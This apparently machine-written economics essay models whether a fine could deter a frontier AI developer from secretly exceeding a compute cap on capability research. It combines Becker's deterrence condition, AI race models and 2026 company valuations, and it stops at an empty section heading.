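# Can a fine outweigh the value of winning the race to transformative AI?

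## The rule, the race and the condition for deterrence

A fine deters a company when the fine, multiplied by the chance that the company will have to pay it, is larger than what the company expects to gain by breaking the rule. A factory that leaves out a filter gains roughly the price of the filter. Frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level, can gain far more. Breaking a rule may save them time in the race to build transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. Whether a fine can outweigh the value of winning depends on what these companies think winning is worth, how often regulators would catch a violator, and how much money a court could collect.

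### Why developers speak of a race

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for slowing, or "pacing", automated AI development. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial pressure can set off a "race to the bottom" in which AI becomes more dangerous, and called for slower gains in capability. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself but agreed with Amodei about the race, describing a handful of companies competing outright for market share and investors' money.

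In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models why no company wants to slow down alone. The model divides a developer's worth into what it has whoever wins and a prize, the extra profit that goes to the developer that wins commercial leadership. The odds of winning the prize depend only on differences in arrival dates, so a rule that makes every developer arrive six months later leaves their odds unchanged. If one developer secretly speeds up while the others keep the rule, its odds rise and theirs fall. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. The industry has not made even that pledge. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no limit on speed and no penalties.

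### The rule and its violation

A limit on speed needs something that an auditor can measure. Several current proposals use computing power, or compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer uses. A developer can use compute to serve customers, to do safety research, or to do capability research, which makes its models stronger. *How to pace the US frontier*, released in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for capability research. The group offers these numbers as examples and calls the scheme tentative.

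Safety and capability research overlap so much that a regulator could hardly tell them apart. The duty to publish solves this problem because a company that must publish whatever it does with its safety compute has little reason to do capability research there. It would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. The group would start the minimum share for safety compute at perhaps 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked. It proposes checking the customer share with auditors who have the access of a privileged employee. It also thinks that interviews with whistleblowers, and legal protection for them, could be sufficient if the government were willing to impose "harsh penalties", which it does not quantify.

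Later proposals limit capability research directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a post on the same group's blog, describe an imaginary developer that cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to about 20%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI does the work of improving AI, by about a year. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives a 10% cap as an example and argues that nearly every form of pacing needs audited figures on compute, because a developer could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different kind of limit, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in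 *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, though less than other options, partly because developers could game the measure. All of these are still proposals, and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice.

Take, then, a simple rule of this kind and one way of breaking it. The law limits each frontier developer to 25% of its compute for capability research. One developer reports 25% and secretly spends 50%, while its rivals comply. (This 25% is a ceiling on capability research and has nothing to do with the AI Futures Project's 25% minimum for safety research.)

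Both shares come from Gan, whose model uses 50% for an unrestrained race. In that model, cutting the share to 25% lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 22.1. This period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that cheated throughout would therefore have a head start of about four months over rivals that kept the rule. A 25% cap is mild compared with caps of 10% or 15%. A stricter cap would slow the compliant rivals more and make the same cheating more valuable, so deterrence would need a larger fine, unless the wider gap were also easier to detect.

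### Becker's condition and the break-even fine

The economist Gary Becker treated crime as a choice like any other. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Utility is the economist's measure of how good an outcome is for the person who gets it. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

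*p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*),

where *Y* is the income from the offence, *p* the probability of conviction and *f* the punishment, expressed in money. The convicted offender pays *f* and keeps *Y*.

For a company that cares only about the average outcome (a "risk-neutral" one), the utility function drops out and sums of money remain. Let *G* be the gain from violation: how much better off a developer expects to be by secretly breaking the rule than by keeping it, before any penalty. Let *F* be the fine, and let *p* be the sanction probability, the chance that the authorities detect the violation, prove it, punish it and collect the money. Compared with keeping the rule, cheating then brings on average

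*p*(*G* − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*G* = *G* − *pF*.

The expected penalty is *pF*. The developer has no reason to cheat once *pF* reaches *G*, so the break-even fine is ***G*/*p***. If the gain is $100 million and the sanction probability is 25%, the break-even fine is $400 million. Over four such violations, the developer would gain $400 million and, on average, pay one fine of the same size.

If the authorities also take the gain away from a violator they catch, cheating brings *G* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *F* with probability *p*, an average of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*. Setting this to zero gives a break-even fine of ***G*(1 − *p*)/*p***. With the same numbers, the break-even fine is $300 million, because the developer keeps $100 million from each of three undetected violations and pays $300 million for the fourth.

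| Sanction probability | Break-even fine if the violator keeps a $100 million gain | Break-even fine if the authorities take the gain away |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $111 million | $11 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $100 million |
| 25% | $400 million | $300 million |
| 10% | $1 billion | $900 million |
| 1% | $10 billion | $9.9 billion |

The two columns always differ by exactly *G*. Confiscation supplies most of the required penalty when detection is nearly certain and almost none when it is rare. It is doubtful how much of a head start can be confiscated. A court can seize profits but not what researchers learned in four extra months, and a developer that has already won the market may keep its customers after paying. *G*/*p* is therefore the safer figure for the fine, and *G*(1 − *p*)/*p* is the minimum if the whole gain can be confiscated.

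Both formulas start from the violator's gain, whereas the usual formula for an efficient fine starts from the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, divide the harm by the probability of detection, so $1,000 of harm and a 25% chance of detection call for a $4,000 fine. Anyone whose gain exceeds the harm will then break the rule and risk the fine, which is the right result in their theory but the wrong one for a cap that lawmakers want every developer to keep. Becker notes that if deterrence were the only aim, punishments could be "made to exceed the gain". Polinsky and Shavell reach the same threshold for rules that set a standard of care: if a company can save $700 by skipping a precaution, any fine with an expected value above $700 makes it take the precaution, which at a 25% chance of detection means any fine above $2,800.

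Three complications can raise the figure. The first concerns attitudes to risk. At the break-even fine cheating is a gamble with an average result of zero, and a founder who enjoys gambles will prefer it to a certain zero. Deterring such a person takes a larger fine, and Becker shows that raising the probability of conviction works better on people who like risk than raising the punishment by the same percentage. (A cautious founder would comply at a lower fine.)

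The fine must be larger if the authorities sometimes punish honest developers by mistake. If an honest developer runs a 5% risk of a fine, cheating raises the risk from 5% to 25%, and the break-even fine rises from $400 million to $500 million. Such mistakes are plausible here, since Dean and Larsen (2026) admit on the website for their full compute proposal that capability research is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases.

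The fine also has to grow with the breach. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observes that a thief who loses a hand for taking $5 might just as well take $5,000. Under a flat fine for exceeding the 25% cap, a developer already at 30% would have no reason to stop short of 50%.

### Whose estimate of the gain counts

A developer decides whether to cheat before anyone knows who will win, so its decision depends on its estimate of *G*. Suppose the head start is worth $100 million, and a regulator that knows this sets the fine at $400 million for a 25% sanction probability. If the developer believes the head start is worth $1 billion, it will cheat, because the expected penalty is only $100 million. Deterring it would have taken a fine of $4 billion. Overestimating the value of transformative AI therefore raises the necessary fine as much as a real increase in that value would.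 Likewise, a developer that thinks regulators would catch it one time in twenty acts on that figure, whatever the true *p* is.

People inside a developer hold different estimates and bear different shares of the fine. Where founders still run the company, their estimate counts most, because they decide how to divide the compute and can order a secret breach. Their gain need not be only financial. Becker defines the income from an offence as monetary plus psychic, and a founder may care a great deal about being the person who builds transformative AI. Suppose a founder owns 10% of the company and values being first, apart from the money, at $5 million. If the company gains $100 million, the founder gains $15 million but bears only a tenth of any fine. At a 25% sanction probability, a $400 million fine would deter the company, but it would take $600 million to deter the founder.

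Polinsky and Shavell discuss the same gap between a firm and its employees. A firm facing the right fine will normally monitor its staff and write contracts that discourage misconduct, but the threat of a pay cut or dismissal may be too weak to stop an employee from committing a violation such as bid rigging. A founder in charge of the firm would have to control their own conduct.

A board can overrule a founder only if it knows about the breach. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish their compute figures through a channel that carries real liability, such as their financial disclosures. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check internally that the figures were true. They also warn of deception by executives and of conspiracies unknown to the leadership.

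Investors would rarely hear of a secret violation, but they decide how much a faster developer is worth, and therefore how much money it can raise and how much the founder's shares will sell for. Employees have more influence on *p* than on *G*, since some of them must run the hidden training jobs and any of them could report the violation. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that many employees are uneasy about the speed of development, although signing a public statement with a thousand colleagues takes less courage than informing on an employer.

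So the founders' estimate matters most, and it is the hardest to observe. Investors' estimates are easier to find because company valuations reflect what they think the prize is worth. Applying Becker's condition to the reference violation requires estimates of how far a four-month head start improves the odds of winning and how much the prize is worth. Besides valuations, investment spending shows how much developers will spend to win it. Their public statements, together with the evidence on whether the first to arrive takes most of the profit, help to show what founders expect. A realistic sanction probability then turns the gain into a break-even fine, which can be compared with the largest fine that the law allows and a company can pay. If that largest fine is below the break-even fine, something other than a larger fine has to deter the violation.

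## What one violation gains

A developer that breaks the compute cap gains only a better chance of winning the prize, since it could have won without the violation and can still lose after it. If three evenly matched companies compete, each starts with a one-in-three chance, so even a violation that guaranteed victory would raise the violator's expected winnings by only two thirds of the prize. A four-month head start adds much less.

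### The parts of the gain

Let Π be the prize, *w*₀ the developer's chance of winning it if it complies, and *w*₁ its chance if it secretly breaks the rule. The gain from violation is then

*G* = (*w*₁ − *w*₀) · Π + earlier profits + compliance costs saved − cost of hiding − the violator's own loss from added catastrophe risk.

Earlier profits arise because a faster developer brings forward everything it will earn, including its base value (what it is worth whoever wins).

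Firms break most rules only to avoid compliance costs, as with the factory and its filter. A compute cap is different because chips that a developer may not use for capability research can still serve paying customers. A violator that moves a quarter of its compute from customers to research loses that revenue, and it still has to pay for audits while trying to deceive the auditors. Unless it has idle chips, its savings from not complying are probably negative in the reference violation.

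Hiding a violation also costs money, because the company has to falsify records and keep the staff who know loyal. It delays sales too, because a company can hardly sell a model it is not supposed to have. But secrecy has strategic value, so a violator hides from its competitors as much as from the regulator. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose new capabilities stay invisible and earn nothing for a fixed time. The longer this lag, the more attractive a secret advance becomes, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

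The same items appear in a model of two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 3.2 if it secretly advances while the other waits. Sole control of the technology, instead of an even share, adds 1.8 to the violator's payoff. A rise in the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 20% subtracts 0.5, and the extra cost of development subtracts 0.6, leaving a net gain of 0.7. Gan admits that the values placed on control and survival are not based on evidence, so the example shows only how the items combine.

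### From compute to the odds of winning

Gan's model of competing companies estimates the largest gain from a violation. It uses a company's share of compute to estimate when that company will reach transformative AI, then uses that date to estimate its chance of winning the race. The reference violation's two compute shares come from this model.

Progress in the model depends on the square root of the compute that a developer puts into research, so doubling that compute makes progress about 41% faster. Each developer's total compute doubles every six months, and its capacity for research therefore doubles every year. Better models also speed up research, tenfold over the takeoff period, but they do so for the fast and the slow developer alike at each level of capability, and the effect drops out of the comparison. A developer that always gives the share *x* of its compute to research finishes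 the takeoff period after *T* months, when

√*x* · (2^(*T*/12) − 1)

reaches a fixed total. At a share of 50% this takes 18 months, which makes the total 0.707 × 1.828 = 1.293. At 25% the square root is 0.5, so 2^(*T*/12) has to reach 3.586, and *T* is 22.1 months. The compliant developer needs only 23% more time, although its research is slower by more than that at any given moment, because it reaches the later stages with more chips.

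The violator finishes 4.1 months early if nobody stops it. If the authorities caught it after 12 months and held it to 25% from then on, it would still finish in just under 20 months and keep about half of its head start.

To turn dates into odds, Gan uses a logit contest, a standard formula in which each competitor's chance is proportional to a weight. Here the weight is *e*^(−κ*T*). The number κ (kappa) measures how much the market rewards early arrival. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by *e*^0.075, or about 1.08. A head start of 4.1 months multiplies them by 1.36. With two level rivals, the violator's chance is

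1.36 / (1.36 + 1 + 1) = 40%,

compared with 33% if it had complied. The rise is about 7 percentage points, and each rival drops to just under 30%. A lead of a full year would give the violator 55%.

These are chances of commercial leadership. In the example the violator is certain to arrive first, and six times in ten another company ends up with the prize, for instance because customers switch to a later model. Everything depends on κ, as other values in the same formula show:

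| Value of κ per month | Chance of winning with a head start of 4.1 months | Rise over one in three | Chance with a head start of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (arrival date does not matter) | 33% | 0 points | 33% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 1 point | 36% |
| 0.0375 | 37% | 4 points | 44% |
| 0.075 (Gan's baseline) | 40% | 7 points | 55% |
| 0.15 | 48% | 15 points | 75% |
| no limit (winner-take-all) | 100% | 67 points | 100% |

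In the last row, the race is winner-take-all, meaning nearly all the profit goes to whoever arrives first. Someone who believes in that kind of race values the same four months at more than nine times Gan's figure. The evidence on market leadership bears on whether arriving early has actually been that profitable.

Tightening the cap from 25% to 10% also raises the gain from one violation, by a factor of about two and a half. Developers held to 10% would need 28.2 months, so a violator at 50% would arrive ten months ahead of them and win with a probability of 52%, a rise of 18 percentage points.

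### What the added danger costs the violator

A developer that speeds up also makes a catastrophe more likely, and it would be among the victims. Gan defines a catastrophe as a failure, or a loss of control over AI, that destroys everything the developers have at stake. The risk rises as models become more capable and as progress speeds up, and it falls as safety research accumulates. A fast developer reaches each level of capability with less of that research done.

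In the model a developer's payoff is

(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for waiting) × (*w* · Π + *B*),

where *w* is its chance of winning and *B* its base value. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the three developers' combined worth. For a prize of $100, each of them then has a base value of $33.33, and a developer that complies expects $66.67 in all.

Breaking the rule adds $7.16 through better odds. Arriving 4.1 months sooner, at Gan's discount rate of about 3% a year, adds another $0.76. (A company that discounts at 15% a year would gain about $3.60 from the earlier date.) Against this stands the danger. If all three developers keep to 25%, the model gives a 65.9% probability of catastrophe over the takeoff period. If one of them moves to 50%, the probability rises to 69.3%. The chance of coming through safely falls from 34.1% to 30.7%, which is a loss of about a tenth,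 and a tenth of everything the violator expects is $7.33. That leaves a gain of 59 cents for every $100 of prize, before any cost of hiding. (All these sums apply to the case in which the industry would have survived if everyone had complied.)

At the risk level of Gan's baseline, the danger almost cancels the gain. This is partly by construction, because Gan chose κ so that companies racing at 50% would find a little more speed just worth its risk. Near that point, the net gain from a change of speed must be small. The violator also counts only its own losses. Each of its two rivals loses almost $10, partly through worse odds of winning and partly through the added danger, and the model leaves out everyone else.

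A developer that does not believe in the danger counts only the $7.16 and the $0.76, for a gain of $7.92. If it instead puts the probability of catastrophe at full speed at 25%, compared with 75% in Gan's baseline, scaling down the danger to match and changing nothing else gives a gain of about $6.30. The same violation is therefore worth between 59 cents and nearly $8, depending on how dangerous the decision-maker believes full speed to be. Regulators who want to be safe should assume the higher figure, because the founders most tempted to cheat are likely to be those who think the risk is smallest.

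The net gain grows quickly as the cap tightens. At a cap of 10%, even a developer that accepts Gan's baseline risk gains $3 to $4 for every $100 the prize is worth, about six times as much as at a cap of 25%.

### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured these inputs. The 18-month takeoff period, the three companies and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgments. Gan assumed the growth of compute, the square-root law, the discount rate and the size of the prize relative to the companies' worth. Gan fitted κ by assuming that racing developers spend 50% of their compute on capability research and working out how strongly the contest would have to reward speed for them to choose that share.

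This method infers how much developers want to win from the danger they accept in order to win, so if the danger is smaller, a weaker desire explains the same behaviour. When Gan refits the model to a 25% risk of catastrophe, the implied κ falls to about 0.01, and the four-month head start raises the violator's chance by less than one percentage point. The $6.30 above uses the same 25%, but it keeps κ at 0.075 and lets the developer want more than 50%, while the refit holds the 50% fixed. If the reward for early arrival is a fact about the market, which seems the more natural reading, a founder's opinion about catastrophe should not change it. But then 0.075 needs its own justification, which the fit provides only for people who accept both the 75% and the 50%.

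The result also depends on the length of the takeoff period. For a 36-month period, Gan's refit gives a κ of 0.096. With that value, four months become a little more than five, and the violator's chance rises by 12 percentage points. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies settle on 50%.

The gain relative to what the developer already expects is a sturdier result. The assumed 50% share determines only the product of κ and the prize's share of the developers' combined worth. If the prize is a quarter of that worth, rather than the half Gan assumed, κ has to double to 0.15. The violation then raises the chance of winning by 15 points, but the prize is smaller, so the gain is still about 11% of what the developer already expects. An error in dividing a company's value between prize and base value therefore has a limited effect on this result, provided that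 κ changes with it. Combining a large prize from one source with a high κ from another would exaggerate the gain.

### Racing for something with a negative expected value

The formula assumes that a violator counts the danger it adds as a loss to itself. Several economists have described races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which this loss does not restrain anyone. AGI is AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work.

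Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who are each able to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost *I*. With probability *s* the system is safe and the leader takes its value *V*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs both players *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: *s* · *V* − (1 − *s*) · *D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *s*) · *D*.

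Both payoffs include the catastrophe, so *D* cancels out when a player compares leading with following, and the player deploys as soon as *s* · *V* exceeds *I*. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe means a loss of 100 and AGI is worth 60. The leader then expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and the follower expects −50. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. A player goes first whenever AGI is worth more than 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe is 200, the lower limit stays at 20 and the upper one rises to 220, so a worse disaster widens the region.

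Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a related result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Companies expect to profit from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. In a news article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate" and hope to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They can also make development safer in markets with few companies, but their effect on the danger reverses at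 the critical size.

Both arguments hold only if the developer's choice does not change the risk of catastrophe. In Tan's game, the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, so waiting prevents nothing. Tan also compares the players' payoffs only at the final moment and does not let them choose how fast to reach it. In the reference violation, by contrast, the rivals are keeping the cap, and a developer that also keeps it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 69.3% to 65.9%. Its calculation should therefore include that risk.

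Fudenberg and Koh model companies that can observe and respond to each other. The danger starts once the most advanced system is ahead of what safety research can handle, and it grows with the gap. If the danger is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels they may either race or hold back, and if it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A company that pauses can count on its rival's wish to survive. This contradicts Tan's claim that the size of the disaster never matters. The two models disagree because Tan's follower can do nothing about the danger, whereas a company in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce it by slowing down. A working cap brings developers closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, but a developer that suspects everyone else of cheating is back in Tan's and will leave the danger out of its calculation.

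Only the violator pays a fine, so unlike the harm from a catastrophe, it affects the comparison between leading and following. Tan calculates that a private liability for deploying an unsafe system would have to be 2*D*, twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, to delay deployment until it made sense for both players together. Tan concedes that no violator could pay that sum if the catastrophe is global ruin. A smaller liability would still raise the value at which a player deploys, though a leader might accept the loss in exchange for total dominance.

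### The fear that a rival will win

The prize measures what a developer gets by winning, but some founders also care who wins if they do not. The oldest formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), includes this motive. In it, several teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and a number called enmity describes their hostility to each other. At an enmity of zero, a team does not mind who succeeds, while at one, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

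Each team in the model has a level of skill, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and a level of safety *s* between zero and one, which is also the probability that its AI turns out well. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* times the enmity *e*, so the cut brings *ε* · *s* · *e*/μ. It costs ε/*n*, because one time in *n* the team would have won anyway and now wins with a more dangerous system. In equilibrium the two are equal and *s* = μ/(*e* · *n*), up to a maximum of one. With three teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, safety is one third and a disaster follows two times in three. Halving the enmity halves the risk to one in three. (These results are for teams that do not know how skilled anyone is.)

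Like the gain formula, this multiplies an added chance of winning by the difference between winning and losing, then subtracts the added danger. If a founder loses *L* on top of the missed prize when a rival wins, the formula can be extended by changing its first term to (*w*₁ − *w*₀) · (Π + *L*). In the reference violation, the better odds are worth $10.74 to a founder who would pay $50 to keep a $100 prize out of a rival's hands, compared with $7.16 to one who cares only about money.

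A developer may also fear that a rival's system would be less safe, which creates a motive Tan calls a "saviour premium". If a developer believes that its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and a rival's has 40%, then being first lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If a catastrophe would do damage of 100, the premium is 10. The premium grows with the damage, so the people who worry most about AI have the strongest reason to hurry. But a founder who cheats for this reason arrives four months sooner with four months less safety research, and has to believe that the company would still be more careful than rivals who took the time.

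Binding rivals to the same rule removes a company's excuse that it must race to avoid falling behind, but the company can still get ahead by breaking the rule. In Gan's contest, a developer that keeps to the 25% cap while two rivals race at 50% has a 27% chance of the prize. Racing too would raise that to 33%, a gain of 6.5 points. If the rivals also keep to the cap, complying doesn't put the developer at a disadvantage, but cheating gains it slightly more, 7.2 points. In Gan's two-country example, advancing is also worth more against a rival that waits (0.7) than against one that races (0.4).

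The saviour premium shrinks if the founder believes the audits. If evidence that rivals keep the rule raises the founder's estimate of their safety from 40% to 48%, the premium drops from 10 to 2. A founder who objects to a rival for other reasons, such as its politics or its owner, keeps the whole of *L*. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while it shows that no rival is close to deploying. Near the end, monitoring could intensify the race, because a developer that sees a rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

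One developer's public restraint is a weak substitute for a rule. UChicago Harris reports that in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credible commitment to go slowly leads competitors to slow down too. Gan finds a much smaller response. If one of three developers nearly stops its capability research, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The same restraint by all three would reduce the risk to 6%.

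Rivals that have followed the rule can also punish a violator by abandoning it themselves. Gan's agreement between two countries has no fine. If a country discovers the other's secret advance in time, it resumes its own programme, and the violator's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0. This loss of 2.2 corresponds to *F* in Becker's condition. Since cheating brings 0.7, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it. Between companies, a law that released the others from the cap after a proven breach would reduce the violator's head start and lower the fine needed for deterrence, but it would also restart the race.

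## What company valuations imply

In Gan's model, a four-month head start is worth about 7% of the prize, before accounting for the added danger. Converting that percentage into dollars requires an estimate of the prize's value, and company valuations provide a rough one.

### The record to December 2026

In September 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion. Fifteen months later its market value was more than eight times as high, and two rivals had also passed $1 trillion.

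| Date | Company | Value | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $183 billion | private funding round |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380 billion | private funding round |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | private funding round |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965 billion | private funding round |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, owner of xAI | $1.75 trillion | stock market listing |
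| July 2026 | OpenAI | $908 billion | resale of existing shares |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | $1.2 trillion | resale of existing shares |
| November 6, 2026 | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | private funding round |
| November 19, 2026 | Anthropic | $1.3 trillion | close of first trading day |
| December 3, 2026 | Anthropic | $1.58 trillion | closing share price |

The July figures come from *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), and OpenAI's latest figure comes from *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, was the largest on record. The shares closed at $121.04 on December 3 (MarketWatch, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*, 2026). The next morning they reached $124.17, then fell to $114.44 (the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌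 跌幅扩大至5.5%*, 2026).

SpaceX's valuation is the hardest of the three to use. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, points out that SpaceX already had a successful rocket business, so its value is a poor guide to what investors pay for xAI. The company has also lost value since its listing. According to 每日经济新闻, it fell nearly 13% on August 5, losing $210 billion and ending at about $1.4 trillion.

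Reports of Anthropic's value on a single day can differ by 40%. On December 3, *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (ABC Bourse, 2026) put the company at nearly $2.2 trillion, while MarketWatch put it at $1.58 trillion, at almost the same share price of about $121. The two probably counted different numbers of shares. MarketWatch's figure implies about 13 billion. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) says the IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which implies 18 billion shares at the IPO price of $83. At $121 each, 18 billion shares are worth $2.2 trillion. The larger count presumably includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. Those people will own part of any prize, so $2.2 trillion may be closer to the value of the whole company, although it is too high if some of them must still pay for their shares.

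### From a valuation to the prize

A developer's value *V* consists of its base value *B* and its chance *w* of winning the prize Π:

*V* = *B* + *w* · Π.

All amounts are in today's money, meaning investors have already discounted them for the wait and for the possibility that the profits never come. Suppose a developer worth $1.2 trillion is one of three with equal chances of winning, and the prize is three times its base value *B*, as in Gan's model. A one-in-three chance of 3*B* is worth *B*, which added to the base value makes the company worth 2*B*. Its base value is then $600 billion and the prize is $1.8 trillion. If the company had no base value, its entire $1.2 trillion valuation would come from its one-in-three chance of winning, so the prize would have to be $3.6 trillion.

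The split between base value and prize is an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the share price. The table applies three different splits to several valuations, always with odds of one in three. The first split is Gan's alternative case, in which the prize is a quarter of the three developers' combined value.

| Value of the developer | Prize equal to base value | Prize three times base value | No base value |
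|---|---|---|---|
| $965 billion (Anthropic, May) | $0.7 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| $1.2 trillion (worked example) | $0.9 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
| $1.25 trillion (OpenAI, November) | $0.9 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| $1.58 trillion (Anthropic, December 3) | $1.2 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| $2.2 trillion (the same, larger share count) | $1.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $6.6 trillion |

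The odds are also debatable. Pejic sees a race between only Anthropic and Google, with OpenAI falling behind because it lacks capital. If a company worth $1.2 trillion has an even chance of winning, and the prize is still three times its base value, the prize drops to about $1.4 trillion.

Adding the developers' values together avoids having to guess each one's odds of winning. One of them will win, so their chances sum to one, and their combined value is the sum of their base values plus one prize. Anthropic is valued at $1.58 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, which together make $2.83 trillion. Google's AI business has no share price of its own, but if it were worth the average of the other two, the total would be about $4.2 trillion. Gan assumes the prize is half of the combined value, which would make it about $2.1 trillion.

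Around $2 trillion is therefore a fair central estimate of what investors believe the prize is worth, and $1 trillion to $5 trillion is a reasonable range. At $1.8 trillion, each percentage point on the chance of winning is worth $18 billion. These are present values, so a fine collected years later has to be discounted in the same way before comparing it with the prize. At 15% a year, $1.8 trillion today is equivalent to $3.6 trillion in five years.

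### The growth that the price requires

An ordinary discounted cash flow calculation estimates a company's value from a forecast of the cash it will earn. Running the calculation in reverse shows how much growth would justify the company's price, which helps in judging whether the valuations above are believable.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. In the third quarter alone it was $17 billion, a pace of $68 billion a year. Suppose that revenue grows from there at a steady rate *g* for ten years and by 3% a year afterwards. Suppose also that the company produces no spare cash for five years, since it spends heavily on data centres, and from the sixth year keeps 25% of its revenue as free cash. If investors demand a return of *r* a year, the value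 in billions of dollars is

*V* = 17 · [*x*⁶ + *x*⁷ + *x*⁸ + *x*⁹ + *x*¹⁰ + *x*¹⁰ · 1.03/(*r* − 0.03)], with *x* = (1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*).

The 17 is 25% of $68 billion, and the last term covers everything after the tenth year. Solving for *g* gives these results:

| Value today | Growth and 2036 revenue at a 10% return | Growth and 2036 revenue at a 15% return |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | 26% a year, $670 billion | 37% a year, $1.6 trillion |
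| $1.58 trillion | 29% a year, $890 billion | 41% a year, $2.1 trillion |
| $2.2 trillion | 34% a year, $1.25 trillion | 46% a year, $3.0 trillion |

These rates look modest next to Anthropic's recent growth, but the company would have to sustain them for a decade from a much larger base. If it kept 40% of its revenue instead of 25%, growth of 23% a year would justify the $1.58 trillion valuation at a 10% return. Continued losses would raise the growth it needs. Stan reports that Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge. OpenAI, which had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, would need faster growth, 33% a year on the same assumptions, to justify its lower valuation of $1.25 trillion.

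The $890 billion valuation is an average over winning and losing. If the prize is three times the base value, Anthropic is worth $790 billion if it loses the race, which corresponds to revenue of about $430 billion in 2036. If it wins, it is worth $3.2 trillion and its revenue has to reach about $1.8 trillion. A one-in-three chance of very large revenue, with a large ordinary software business as the alternative, is therefore enough to justify the price, even for investors who don't believe that Anthropic will probably transform the economy.

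Some analysts are skeptical even of Anthropic's ordinary business. In October, the research firm New Constructs estimated that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At a 10% return, the calculation above gives that value for a company whose revenue hardly grows again. The corresponding prize, at three times base value, is only $216 billion.

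### A six-week delay and the share price

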